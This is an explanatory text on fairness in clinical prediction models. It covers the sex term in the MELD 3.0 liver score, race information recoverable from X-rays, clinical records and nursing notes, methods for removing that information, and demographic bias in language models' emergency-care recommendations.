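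### Transplants and deaths since 2023

*MELD 3.0 and PELD-CR 12 Month Monitoring Report* (Plasencia, 2025) compared the year before the change with the year after it. The last row of the table is calculated from the report's counts.

| Outcome | Women, before and after | Men, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Transplants per 100 person-years of waiting | 78.7 → 112.0 | 92.4 → 108.9 |
| Deaths or removals as too sick, per 100 person-years | 19.5 → 20.6 | 16.9 → 17.2 |
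| Deaths or removals as too sick, as a share of those who waited | 8.8% → 7.7% | 7.4% → 6.9% |

The gap in transplant rates closed. Transplants became more common for everyone, so the new score cannot account for the whole increase among women. But if women's rate had risen only in proportion to men's, it would have reached about 93 rather than 112.

Women's rate of death or removal per year of waiting rose slightly, though chance could explain the increase, and it stayed higher than men's. The share of women on the list who died or were removed fell, and the gap between women and men on this measure narrowed from 1.4 to 0.8 percentage points. The rate rose while the share fell because women got transplants faster. The number of women who died or became too sick fell from 712 to 667, but the total time women spent waiting fell by a larger proportion, so the rate per year went up. The rate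 measures the danger of each year on the list, while the share also reflects how quickly women leave it with a new liver, which is what the score can change.

A multi-centre study described in UPMC's *MELD 3.0* (2025) also found a smaller gap between women and men. It followed candidates for 90 days after listing and excluded those granted exceptions at listing. Women's chance of a transplant rose from 46.0% to 50.6%, and men's from 51.7% to 53.8%. Women's survival rose from 91.5% to 92.1%, while men's fell from 93.6% to 93.2%. Allison Kwong, who helped develop MELD 3.0, went further in AASLD's *Updated Model Reduces Liver Transplant Disparities for Women*, saying that death rates on the waiting list and transplant rates were now the same for both sexes. The official figures support her claim about transplant rates but not her claim about death rates.

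*Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation* (Di Napoli, Nydam and colleagues, 2026) gives the most negative assessment of MELD 3.0, concluding that it failed to close the survival gap. Estimated 180-day survival fell from 92.9% to 92.3% for women and from 93.9% to 92.8% for men. The gap halved, from about 1.0 to 0.5 percentage points, but only because men's survival fell further, and the estimates are too imprecise to show a real change. The analysis also stops following patients when they leave the waiting list, so it can miss much of the benefit to a woman who gets a liver sooner. The study provides good evidence that waiting is still more dangerous for women, but its evidence that the new score did not help them is weak.

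The gain may not have lasted. Tanaka, Shane and Lai (2025), in *Sex and body size disparities under MELD 3.0*, analysed 60,159 candidates listed between February 2020 and September 2024. They compared the change among women with the change among men over the same period (a difference-in-differences design), which removes any general rise in transplants. Before the reform, women's odds of a transplant on a given day were 14% lower than men's. When the reform took effect, women's odds rose 36% relative to men's, but the estimated gain then shrank and by the end of the study had become a 19% relative loss. That last figure comes from a trend fitted over little more than a year, and the UPMC study found signs that the disparity was still narrowing in the second half of the first year.

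### Whether sex is the right correction

Low muscle mass causes the problem with creatinine, and sex is only a rough proxy for muscle mass. During the public consultation, some commenters pointed out that the new formula gives points to muscular women but not to men with little muscle. The committee agreed that muscle mass was the more direct target but rejected it because hospitals have no standard, widely available way to measure it.

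Height, which every hospital records, was the main alternative to sex. Kim and colleagues found that a model with both worked no better than a model with one, because the two were so closely related, and that sex had the larger and more consistent effect on deaths. Short men were less likely than tall men to get a transplant but no more likely to die waiting. The committee concluded that a score that predicts death should include sex, and that separate rules for matching donors and recipients should address the difficulty of finding small livers.

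The results since 2023 suggest that those separate rules are needed. When Tanaka and colleagues adjusted for height, the difference in transplant rates between women and men disappeared. In Plasencia's figures, candidates no taller than 150 cm received 31 fewer transplants per 100 person-years than those at least 176 cm tall before the reform, and 29 fewer after it, so the points for being female hardly changed the disadvantage of being short. Di Napoli and colleagues cite an earlier proposal to give the shortest candidates one or two extra points. This might equalise access, but the score would no longer purely predict death, because some points would compensate for a shortage of suitable organs.

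Another option is to replace creatinine with an estimate of kidney function, which improved predictions of death in studies cited by Di Napoli and colleagues. Kim and colleagues had considered this, but the common kidney equations then included race. A race-free equation has since removed that objection, but it includes sex as an input, so a liver score that used it would still depend on sex. Cystatin C might reduce the need for a sex term, but the committee found that too few liver patients had the test.

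*Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*, a review of American organ allocation, argues that adjustments such as the points for women seem to contradict MELD's original purpose as an objective measure of disease severity. But a score that underestimates women's risk of death measures severity poorly, and the sex term makes it more accurate. It is harder to decide which other attributes this reasoning justifies adding. Di Napoli and colleagues want to add age, because candidates aged 65 or over had 3.5 times the death rate of those aged 18 to 35. If accuracy alone justifies including sex, it also supports including age, and would support including race if race improved the predictions. Sex has an additional justification that the others may lack, since including it corrects a known fault in one of the score's own measurements. Each added attribute also lowers some candidates' priority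 in the ranking, so greater accuracy alone cannot settle whether to include it.

### Two calculators that kept race

Some professional bodies have defended race terms on similar grounds. Adibi and Sadatsafavi report that two medical societies refused to remove race from their calculators for thoracic surgery and osteoporotic fracture. The societies said removal would reduce accuracy disproportionately, which they considered unfair to underserved groups. The breast cancer calculator shows that such a loss of accuracy can occur.

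The opposing view also has professional support. Adibi and Sadatsafavi report that a task force of the American Society for Bone and Mineral Research was among those that recommended changing how fracture calculators use race, or removing it. Vyas and colleagues had objected to both kinds of tool because their race terms can lead doctors to give Black patients less care.

Each side's argument is stronger for one calculator than for the other. A patient deciding whether to have an operation needs an accurate estimate of the danger, which favours keeping race if the higher risk also holds at the hospital performing the operation. Fracture prediction depends more on the quality of the records. If doctors miss fractures more often in Black women than in white women, a race term will reproduce that label bias. The sex term in MELD 3.0 is less prone to this bias because it was fitted to deaths,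 which registries record far more reliably.

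## Medical images that reveal race

The developers of a liver score or a cancer calculator choose whether to include race or sex as an input. A neural network that reads chest X-rays usually receives only pixels, so it satisfies fairness through unawareness by default. But pixels can together form a proxy variable for race, much as a postcode can, and a network can find patterns in them that radiologists do not see, so it may still receive information about race.

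### Recovering race from pixels

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. They used about 680,000 chest X-rays from three American collections, along with chest CT scans, mammograms, and X-rays of the hand and neck. They left out Hispanic patients, whom the collections recorded in different ways, and groups too small to analyse.

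The networks identified Black patients from chest X-rays with AUCs between 0.94 and 0.99. AUCs were 0.96 or higher when a network trained on one collection of X-rays was tested on another. The AUC was 0.96 for CT scans (0.87 to 0.90 on scans from other sources), about 0.9 for hand and neck X-rays, and 0.81 for mammograms. Radiologists had generally assumed that nobody could tell a patient's race from such images.

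Gichoya and colleagues tested whether the networks were recognising something else that differs between racial groups, such as body size or disease. For each of several candidates, they either tried to predict race from it without the image or removed it from the image.

| What the model received | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses | 0.61 at most |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
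| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together | 0.65 |
| Chest X-rays in which doctors had found no disease | 0.94 |
| Chest X-rays without their brightest areas, such as bone | 0.94 to 0.96 |

Degrading the images did not remove the information either. The AUC was above 0.95 at a resolution of 160 × 160 pixels, and the networks still did better than chance at 4 × 4. One-ninth of an X-ray was usually almost as informative as the whole. When Gichoya and colleagues filtered out everything except fine texture, the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the image was an X-ray, but the networks could still predict race. Blurring lowered the AUC the most, to between 0.64 and 0.72.

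However, when the team trained a network on data with an equal distribution of diseases, the AUC fell to 0.75. Balancing a dataset often means discarding images, so a smaller training set might explain the fall. Disease may also matter more than the other tests suggest.

The results for heart ultrasound were different. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, trained a network on 99,909 videos from Stanford and tested it on patients in Los Angeles. It predicted sex well, with an AUC of 0.85, but its AUCs for race were only 0.63 to 0.71. They then altered the training data so that most White patients were men and most other patients were women. As they increased this imbalance, the network's AUC for race rose towards 0.84, the AUC for recognising sex. With equal numbers of men and women in each group, the AUC for race was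 0.57. The network could evidently score well on race by recognising sex, and imbalances in age had the same effect.

Duffy and colleagues also found that a list of patients' illnesses predicted race with an AUC of 0.62, close to the 0.65 that Gichoya and colleagues got from age, sex, diagnoses and body build. Such factors could therefore explain most of what the ultrasound networks achieved but only a small part of the result for chest X-rays, and the rest remains unexplained. These factors are still a problem for a developer who wants an unaware model, because sex and illness together are a proxy variable if they reveal race.

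Gichoya and colleagues concluded that making image models "colorblind" might be impossible. However, they did not measure any new disparity in diagnosis, and a network trained to detect disease might not use race, even if it could be trained to predict it.

### Encoding race and using it

A typical X-ray network turns each image into a list of numbers called features, of which there are 1,024 in a common design. Its final layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for disease:

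score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

A network's features encode race if someone can work out a patient's race from them. Suppose two features are one unit higher, on average, in Black patients than in White patients, and the other features do not differ. If the final layer gives those two features weights of 2 and −2, the difference cancels out and the average disease score is the same in both groups, so the network encodes race but does not use it. If the weights are 2 and 1, Black patients score three units higher on average. That would not prove that the network uses race as a shortcut, because the disease may be more common among Black patients.

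Gichoya's team had tested whether networks trained to detect disease also encode race. They froze all but the final layer of one such network and trained a new final layer to predict race, which it did successfully. Glocker, Jones and colleagues repeated the test in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023), using networks whose training had given no incentive to encode race.

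| Network beneath the new final layer | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Trained to detect disease in all patients | 0.78–0.80 |
| Trained to detect disease in White patients only | 0.77–0.79 |
| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.77–0.79 |
| Random weights, no training | 0.67–0.75 |

A network trained on photographs of animals and furniture passes the test as easily as the disease network, even though it cannot have learned to use race in diagnosis. The test can therefore show whether a network's features contain usable information about race, but not that the network uses that information to make a diagnosis.

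Glocker and colleagues then found that, in X-rays from a Boston hospital, their network wrongly labelled 25% of the Black patients who had a disease as having none, compared with 19% of the White patients. But the Black patients in the test data were younger and healthier on average. When the team resampled the test data so that the groups matched in age and disease rates, the figures became 21% and 20%, so most of the disparity had come from the make-up of the test data. In X-rays from Stanford, resampling barely changed the disparity in detecting fluid around the lungs. The network detected 71% of cases in Black patients and 77% in White patients before resampling, and 72% and 78% after.

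To find out whether race was behind the remaining gap, they trained another network to predict disease, sex and race at the same time. If race helped with diagnosis, this should have changed the accuracy for disease, but it made almost no difference. Race and disease also varied along different directions in the features. In the original disease network, plots of the features showed no visible pattern by race, although statistical tests found small racial differences in the disease scores.

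Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the networks used race, but could not rule out a weak effect. Resampling also cannot correct label bias, which would arise here if doctors had missed fluid more often in one group than in another.

### Encoding and unequal errors

Another way to test whether networks use an attribute is to train many of them and check whether those that encode it more strongly also have more unequal errors. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* sets out this approach. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied it to 3,456 networks, trained on the Boston X-rays with different methods and settings. They measured the gap between groups in how often the networks missed a disease or labelled a sick patient healthy, the errors most likely to delay treatment.

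Networks that encoded demographic attributes more strongly tended to have larger gaps between groups. The correlation was 0.71 for race in detecting fluid around the lungs, and 0.81 for sex and race combined in identifying patients without disease. For age, it was above 0.8 in two tasks.

This is stronger evidence that the networks use race than the frozen-network test, but it is still a correlation across networks. A training method that weakens the encoding of race may also change a network's errors in other ways. Unlike Glocker's team, Yang and colleagues did not resample the test data, so differences in age and illness could account for part of the gaps.

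### Hiding race from the network during training

If encoding race leads to unequal errors, a developer can try to remove the encoding. The usual method, adversarial removal, adds a second final layer, called the adversary, that predicts race from the same features the original final layer uses to predict disease.

In each round of training, the network processes a batch of images and the two layers make their predictions. The training program then adjusts the adversary's weights to make its predictions of race more accurate. Finally, it adjusts the rest of the network to make the predictions of disease better and those of race worse. It does the latter by reversing the sign of the adversary's correction before passing it back, a step known as gradient reversal. The shared part of the network therefore moves towards lower values of

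disease error − λ × race error

The developer chooses λ, which sets how much weight training gives to hiding race relative to detecting disease. Over many rounds, the adversary gets better at finding traces of race, and the network gets better at erasing them. The developer then discards the adversary, leaving a model that takes only an image as input. The model satisfies unawareness in use, but building it requires knowing the race of the patients in the training data.

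If the method worked perfectly, the features would have the same distribution in every racial group. The predictions would then satisfy independence, which is a poor goal when a disease is more common in one group. A variant hides race only among patients with the same diagnosis, to achieve separation instead.

Yang and colleagues tried both versions, along with methods that give more weight to some groups during training. Ordinary networks missed enlarged hearts at rates that differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 or over. Adversarial removal and one of the weighting methods could close this gap with little loss of AUC.

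Among networks that identified patients without disease, those with more equal error rates across racial groups had less equal calibration (a correlation of −0.64). For age, the correlation was stronger (−0.85). Fairer networks also had lower average precision and F1 scores, which both fall when a model raises more false alarms. Calibration became less equal because separation conflicts with calibration within groups. A hospital that checked only AUC and error rates would not notice the difference in calibration.

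### Four ways to treat race in one classifier

In *Positive-Sum Fairness*, Belhadj, Park and colleagues (2024) compared four networks that differed in how they treated race. They trained all four on 237,972 of the Boston X-rays to detect lung lesions, pneumonia, fluid around the lungs, and consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the lung's air spaces.

| Treatment of race | Inputs in use | Result compared with ignoring race |
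|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Image | – |
| Receive | Image and recorded race | Higher AUC overall and a wider gap between groups, but no group worse off |
| Learn (predict race as well as disease) | Image | Usually lower AUC, with no consistent effect on the gap |
| Suppress (adversarial removal) | Image | Narrower gap for lesions and consolidation, similar for the other two, but some groups worse off |

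Three of the four networks satisfy fairness through unawareness, but they behave differently. The network that received race as an input performed best overall. This suggests that the network that ignored race had not been using all the racial information in the images, since otherwise adding race as an input should not have improved performance.

Belhadj and colleagues argue that a wider gap between groups is acceptable if it comes from better performance and no group does worse than before, a standard they call positive-sum fairness. By this standard, giving the network race was better than suppressing it. But the standard only compares each group's performance with its performance under the first network, so a change that helped only the group already best served would also meet it. The test set had only 3,403 images across five racial groups, so the smallest groups could appear worse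 off, or not, by chance.

### Fair at one hospital and unfair at another

Yang and colleagues also tested their Boston networks on X-rays from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. The networks that were most accurate in Boston tended to be the most accurate elsewhere, but fairness transferred much less reliably. When the networks detected fluid around the lungs and fairness was compared across age groups, the correlation between a network's fairness in Boston and its fairness elsewhere was 0.98. For collapsed lungs, compared across groups defined by both sex and race, it was −0.50, so networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative in five of the 16 combinations of disease and attribute, and weak in three more.

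The reason is that moving a network to a new hospital rarely affects every group equally. For two groups,

new gap = old gap + change in group 1's error rate − change in group 2's error rate

A network trained at Stanford to recognise patients without disease labelled sick women and sick men healthy at rates only 0.1 percentage points apart. On the Boston X-rays, this error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, so the gap grew to 3.2. Hospitals differ in their patients, in how common each disease is and in how they take X-rays, so a developer who has equalised the errors at one hospital cannot control how much each group's errors will change at another.

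For a developer with data from only one hospital, choosing the network that encodes the least demographic information is a better strategy than choosing the one with the smallest gap there. Yang and colleagues found that it led to smaller gaps elsewhere on average, and that adversarial removal transferred best of the six training methods. This is the strongest support in imaging research for keeping sensitive attributes out of a model's internal representations, as opposed to its list of inputs. The evidence on race is limited, because only the Boston and Stanford collections recorded it and the others could test only age and sex.

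### Foundation models and lung screening since 2025

Developers now often start from a foundation model, a large network that has already learned general features from a huge collection of images, and add a small layer for each disease. *Foundation Models Fail to Close* (2025), a conference study of 243,331 chest X-rays, found that the gap in false positive rates between Black and White patients was about as large with foundation models as with an ordinary network, which had a gap of 7.1 percentage points. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) compared a foundation model with three radiologists who had more than ten years' experience. Across 480 X-rays, the model's features predicted patients' sex, age and race more accurately than the radiologists did.

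Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tested whether such features matter for diagnosis. They used linear regression to predict each feature from an attribute, subtracted the prediction, retrained the disease classifier on the remainder, and measured how far its AUC fell. The table gives averages for six foundation models and ten X-ray findings.

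| Attribute | AUC for recovering it from the features | Fall in AUC for the findings after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was harder to recover than race, but removing it did 12 times as much damage. The best predictor of damage was how strongly an attribute was associated with the finding among the hospital's patients. Heart failure often causes fluid and an enlarged heart, both visible on an X-ray.

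Removing race also barely improved fairness. The gap in AUC between the best and worst served of four racial groups was 0.071 before and 0.070 after. When Kim and colleagues also removed information about heart failure and an irregular heartbeat, the gap widened to 0.079 because the classifier lost useful information, which affected some groups more than others. They attribute the gap mainly to differences in how often and in what form the findings occur in each group, and partly to chance in the smaller groups.

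These results seem to conflict with those of Yang and colleagues, who found that networks with weaker encoding made more equal errors, possibly because the two studies used different measures. Yang's team compared error rates at a decision threshold, while Kim's removal test compared AUCs, which do not depend on a threshold. A model can rank patients equally well in two groups and still miss more disease in one of them. The removal was also incomplete. A more flexible network could still recover race from the cleaned features with an AUC of 0.91, so a disease classifier of the same kind might use it. Hospitals often retrain the whole foundation model on their own images, and Kim and colleagues did not test how this affects the use of race.

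Researchers are still looking for better ways to remove the information. *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026) compares a new method with adversarial removal and five other approaches. It measures both the gaps in predictions and how well a classifier can still recover age, sex and ethnicity from the features. But it divides ethnicity only into White and non-White, which could hide differences between Black and Asian patients.

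*Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening* (Gaur, Vitale and colleagues, 2025) examined two networks that estimate cancer risk from CT scans. Sybil, which uses the whole scan, had an AUC of 0.88 for women and 0.81 for men. Venkadesh21 uses only a small block of tissue around each suspicious spot. With the threshold set so that 90% of people without cancer got a negative result, it missed 61% of cancers in Black participants and 31% in White participants. Differences in recorded clinical risk factors did not explain either disparity.

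The figure for Black participants comes from 28 scans with cancer. The network caught about 11 of them, and the interval for the share it missed runs from 41% to 77%. White participants provided 93% of the scans in the evaluation, and both networks were trained on similar groups from the same American trial. Gaur and colleagues did not test whether Venkadesh21 encodes race. Its training data may have included too few cancers in Black patients for it to recognise them reliably, and removing information about race would not add the missing examples.

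## Postcodes, clinical notes and language models

Radiologists cannot see the clues to race in a chest X-ray. Many clinical models instead use data such as diagnoses, laboratory results and nurses' notes, where a developer can look for proxy variables and delete them one at a time. But some of these proxies are also signs of illness, and others are too numerous to delete.

### A length-of-stay model in Chicago

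At the end of 2017, data scientists at the University of Chicago's hospitals began building a model to predict how long patients would stay. The hospital planned to assign case managers, who remove obstacles to discharge, to the patients likely to be ready to leave soonest. According to Nordling's *A fairer way forward for AI in health care*, the team used three years of records and began with clinical data alone. When they added other information, postcode was one of the best predictors.

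Marshall Chin, a physician who worked on a model of how long patients stayed in hospital, explains in UChicago Medicine's *How to make software algorithms for health care fair and equal* that adding postcodes made the model more accurate. Patients from poor and mostly African American neighbourhoods stayed longer, but the team could not tell why. They might have arrived sicker, or doctors might have been less likely to prescribe the drugs they needed. Using postcodes would also have sent extra case managers to a mostly White, richer and better educated group of patients. The data scientists noticed this in time and worked with the hospital's diversity committee on formal checks for new algorithms.

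Suppose two patients' clinical records each suggest a stay of 4.0 days, but adding their postcodes changes the predictions to 3.6 days for the patient from a richer neighbourhood and 4.5 for the patient from a poorer one. If the hospital gives a case manager to everyone with a prediction below four days, only the first patient gets one, even if both predictions are right. If the hospital had instead offered case managers to the patients with the longest predicted stays, the same postcodes would have favoured the second patient. The harm came from combining the postcode with a rule that gave help to those who needed it least. Dropping the postcode would probably have made the allocation less unequal, but it would have left that rule in place.

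Chin and several researchers at Google used the case as an example in *Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity* (Rajkomar, Hardt and colleagues, 2018). They chose not to recommend unawareness, because complex models can infer the missing attribute and removing inputs may worsen predictions for everyone. For decisions like this one, they suggested equal allocation, in which each group receives its proportionate share of the help, adjusted if necessary for differences in illness. A hospital can do this by setting different thresholds for different groups.

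Chin also describes how poorer patients may be admitted to different hospitals at different times, so each hospital has only part of their history. A model trained on those records is likely to be less accurate for these patients whatever its inputs, so deleting postcodes does not solve the problem.

### How much routine records reveal about race

Postcode is an obvious proxy for race in a segregated city. Computer scientists often claim that individual proxies hardly matter, because a model with enough inputs can infer race almost perfectly from many weak clues. *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?* (Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues, 2023) tested this claim on the records of 5,178,620 American primary care patients who had reported their race.

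The first model used only census and mortgage statistics on how common each patient's first name, surname and neighbourhood were in each racial group. Adding about 1,200 other inputs, including age, marital status, language, insurance, vital signs, allergies, diagnoses and procedures, raised the share of Black patients whom the model correctly identified only from 40% to 44%. The other inputs on their own never predicted race as well as names and addresses alone.

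The claim assumes that the clues are independent, which medical facts rarely are. Many are also rare. Sickle cell disorders appeared in the records of 67 in every 10,000 Black patients and 3 in every 10,000 White patients. Given the make-up of this population, about 73% of the Black and White patients with that diagnosis would be Black. But more than 99% of Black patients do not have it, and its absence gives almost no information about their race.

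This is reassuring for some models, but the comparison is demanding. Few clinical models take patients' names as inputs, so a developer needs to know what the remaining data reveal on their own. Cheng and colleagues cite an earlier network that predicted race with an AUC of 0.833 from the diagnoses and demographic details of 1.5 million patients in Chicago and New York. In their own data, only about 15% of patients had a recorded language, which may be why language added so little, and the inputs did not include laboratory results.

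Intensive care records contain many laboratory results. Liao and Voldman (2024), in *Learning and diSentangling patient static information from time-series Electronic hEalth Records (STEER)*, used 108 measurements tracked over time, covering laboratory tests, vital signs and treatments, from 38,766 intensive care stays in Boston. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, used only heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen level. They paired 844 Black patients from hospitals across the United States with 844 White patients from the same group of hospitals, matched for similar age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness.

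| Inputs | Comparison | AUC for race |
|---|---|---|
| Names and neighbourhoods (Cheng and colleagues) | Black patients and all others | 0.917 |
| The same, with about 1,200 other inputs (Cheng and colleagues) | Black patients and all others | 0.931 |
| 108 laboratory, vital-sign and treatment measurements (Liao and Voldman) | Black and White patients | 0.833 |
| Four vital signs (Velichkovska and colleagues) | Black and White patients, matched | 0.74 |

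An AUC of 0.74 is well above chance, but the model still makes many mistakes. Velichkovska and colleagues describe it as correct for two patients in three, and it did no better than chance among patients with heart failure. Vital signs are therefore a much weaker proxy than an address, though few people would have expected them to be a proxy at all.

### Testing and removing proxy variables

The usual audit for proxy variables uses a second model to guess the sensitive attribute from the first model's inputs. Ceccon and colleagues used this test, and to lower the second model's AUC, they repeatedly removed the input most closely related to the attribute.

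After removing each input, the developer retrains the clinical model and compares its accuracy, calibration and false negative rate in each group with those of the earlier version. If accuracy hardly changes and the groups' errors become more equal, the developer has a good reason to leave the input out. If the model starts missing more illness in one group, the input was supplying medical information about that group. If nothing changes, the remaining inputs may be supplying the same information, or the model may not have been using the input. These tests need an outcome free of label bias.

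A model can be unsafe even when the AUC is low, because a proxy variable that identifies only a few patients can still harm them, and the work on X-rays showed that a high AUC does not prove that the model uses race. Liao and Voldman tried to address more directly whether a model uses race. They trained a model to predict how badly a patient's organs would be failing a day later, on a scale from 0 to 24. Its typical error was 1.69 points, and it stayed between 1.69 and 1.70 when they added race, age, sex and 15 existing illnesses as inputs. They took this as support for their view that the measurements already contained the added information. But the result would be the same if race had no bearing on organ failure once the model had the laboratory results, in which case there would be little reason for concern.

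A developer can keep the inputs and try to separate the sensitive information in them from the rest. Liao and Voldman built a network that compresses a patient's record into two parts, one meant to hold the sensitive attribute and the other everything else, and makes its clinical prediction from the second part only. In the best version for race, the typical error rose slightly, from 1.69 to 1.76. But they judged the separation by how well the first part predicted race, with an AUC of 0.755. To show that the clinical predictions no longer depend on race, they would also need to test how much information about race remains in the second part.

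*Interpretable Predictive Models to Understand Risk Factors for Maternal and Fetal Outcomes* proposes a simpler method, which uses race in training and then cancels its effect. *Interpretable Predictive Models to Understand Risk Factors for Maternal and Fetal Outcomes* (2023) studies complications of childbirth with models that add up a separate contribution from each input:

log-odds of the outcome = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + g(race)

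Before using the model, the developer sets the race term, g(race), to zero for every patient. Because the model had race during training, the other terms were less likely to absorb its effect. If the developer has centred the race term on its average, setting it to zero gives every patient the average contribution, whereas leaving the race field blank would give them the default group's contribution.

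In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, an unaware model predicted a 10.2% risk for residents of the postcode where most of group B lived. A model trained with group membership would learn that the postcode itself makes no difference and, with its group term then cancelled, would predict about 6.9% for everyone. That is below the 7.5% treatment threshold, so the 180 members of B who had qualified because of their postcode would go untreated. If most of B's diagnoses were missing from the records, the same method would predict about 5.5% for everyone, which is better for B than the 4.6% the unaware model predicted for that postcode.

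### When a proxy variable is also a clinical sign

A hospital can leave postcodes out of a model more easily than oxygen levels, which can also carry information about race. Velichkovska and colleagues found that pulse oximeter readings were the most informative about race of all their inputs. A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in the blood by shining light through a finger, and skin colour affects the reading. When the team combined these readings with heart and breathing rates, the AUC for race was 0.72. It fell to 0.60 when they instead used oxygen levels measured through a tube in an artery.

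The typical pulse oximeter reading was 99% for Black patients and 98% for White patients, although their typical arterial oxygen levels were almost equal, at 97.6% and 97.4%. The oximeter reading was therefore about 1.4 points higher than the arterial level for Black patients and about 0.6 points higher for White patients. These figures summarize whole groups, and the two measurements were not necessarily taken at the same time, but they fit earlier evidence that the device can make Black patients look better oxygenated than they are.

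Deleting the pulse oximeter reading would remove a proxy for race, but also one of the best warnings that a patient is in danger. If the reading stays in a model that isn't given race, the device's error goes uncorrected, and the model treats the same reading alike for a Black patient and a White patient even if the Black patient has less oxygen in the blood. A model that is given race could learn to interpret the readings differently, much as the old kidney equations did with creatinine. A device that worked equally well on all skin would be better than either approach, because it would remove both the clinical error and the clue to race.

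The oximeter explains only part of the result. The AUC was still 0.64 with arterial measurements of oxygen and blood pressure, and Velichkovska and colleagues could not identify the source of the remaining signal. How often staff took measurements revealed little about race, with an AUC of 0.57. The researchers conclude that developers cannot remove vital signs from clinical models and should instead use recorded race to check for unequal errors. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* similarly suggests that, in emergency departments, race may be more suitable for auditing a model than for making its predictions.

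### Race in nurses' notes

Structured records limit what staff can enter, while notes also contain what a nurse noticed, whom the patient talked about and how the nurse felt about the conversation. In *Write It Like You See It* (2022), Adam, Yang and colleagues collected nursing notes on patients recorded as Black or White, 28,032 at a Boston hospital and 29,807 at one in New York. They deleted explicit mentions of race, such as "African-American" and "Caucasian", and in the New York notes they also deleted area codes, neighbourhoods and hospitals that pointed to a patient's race.

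Their best model counted the words in each patient's notes and ignored word order. It still predicted race with an AUC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. A model in an earlier study of Boston notes reached only 0.62, but that study grouped all non-White patients together, which makes differences harder to find.

Some of the informative words reflected real differences in illness. "Sickle" and "asthma" pointed to Black patients, and both conditions are more common among them. "Baptist", "kosher" and "Russian" concerned religion or background and had little to do with treatment. Other words are harder to excuse. Mentions of bruising, redness and paleness pointed to White patients, though nurses need to notice all three in all patients. In New York, "demanding" appeared in the notes of 1.2% of Black patients and 0.5% of White patients. Even among married women in Boston, notes mentioned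 a husband for 64% of White patients and 50% of Black patients.

A word can belong to more than one of these categories. "Difficult", for example, was more common in Black patients' notes. A "difficult stick" is someone whose veins are hard to reach with a needle, which is useful to record, but a "very difficult" patient may only be someone the nurse disliked. Fewer mentions of bruising could mean that nurses overlooked bruises on darker skin, or that these patients had fewer of them. Adam and colleagues could not tell which from the notes alone, because that would require examining the patients.

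Deleting the 25 words most predictive of each race helped only partly, lowering the AUC in Boston from 0.83 to 0.73. The team also trained SciBERT, a small language model built on scientific papers, to predict race from individual notes. It classified a note about a family meeting and a mother's visit as describing a Black patient. The prediction changed to White when the researchers added a sentence calling the family "loving and caring", words that a list of terms to delete would be unlikely to include.

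Adam and colleagues then asked 42 physicians to guess patients' race from ten redacted notes. The physicians were right 54% of the time and described about three-quarters of their answers as complete guesses, so a doctor reading such notes would probably not recognise the clues to race. The result is weaker evidence that the model was better at the task, because the researchers had chosen four notes that a model classified correctly, four that it got wrong and two on which it was unsure. On these ten notes, the model therefore had no clear advantage. The best models also used all of a patient's notes.

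To see whether the hidden information could affect care, the team ran a simulation with real notes and invented treatment decisions. They took 2,014 Black and 2,014 White adults and randomly assigned half of them an imaginary condition that called for treatment, such as severe pain. Among patients with the condition, they made treatment less common for Black patients than for White patients. They trained a model on these decisions, giving it the redacted notes and whether each patient had the condition, but not the patient's race.

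The model reproduced part of the bias. When eligible Black patients were 10 percentage points less likely to be treated in the training data, the model's recommendations differed by about 3 points. A 30-point difference produced a gap of nearly 10. Since the condition was equally common in both groups and unrelated to the notes, the gap could only have come from racial clues in the text. Adam and colleagues suggest that the gap was smaller than in the training data because the model could not predict race perfectly. Leaving out race therefore gave some protection in this simulation, but it was far from complete. The experiment shows how bias in treatment decisions can reach a model through redacted notes, but it does not measure how often this happens in hospitals.

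### Language models that advise on care

A general language model can give medical advice without any training on a hospital's own decisions. It has learned associations between words from an enormous amount of text, so a hospital cannot make it unaware by dropping a column from a dataset. The hospital can control the prompt, which is the text the model receives about a patient.

Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, tested whether stating a patient's demographics changes the models' answers. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, half real and half synthetic. Each case came in 32 versions with identical clinical details. One version had no demographic label, and the others described the patient as, for example, Black, homeless, gay or rich. The team compared over 1.7 million answers with those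 for the unlabelled version and with physicians' judgements.

The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as the physicians considered appropriate. They recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients labelled as having a high income, and often recommended only basic tests or none for those labelled as having a low or middle income.

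An unnecessary psychiatric assessment can delay the treatment a patient came for, and a missing scan can leave an injury undiagnosed. A difference in care is justified if the stated fact changes which care would be best for that patient. For example, a patient's sex affects whether a doctor should consider pregnancy as a cause of abdominal pain, and someone with nowhere to live may need a different plan for leaving hospital. Income does not change what a scan would reveal about a head injury. It may affect whether the patient can pay, but the patient and doctor should discuss that, and a model that omits the scan without notice prevents the discussion.

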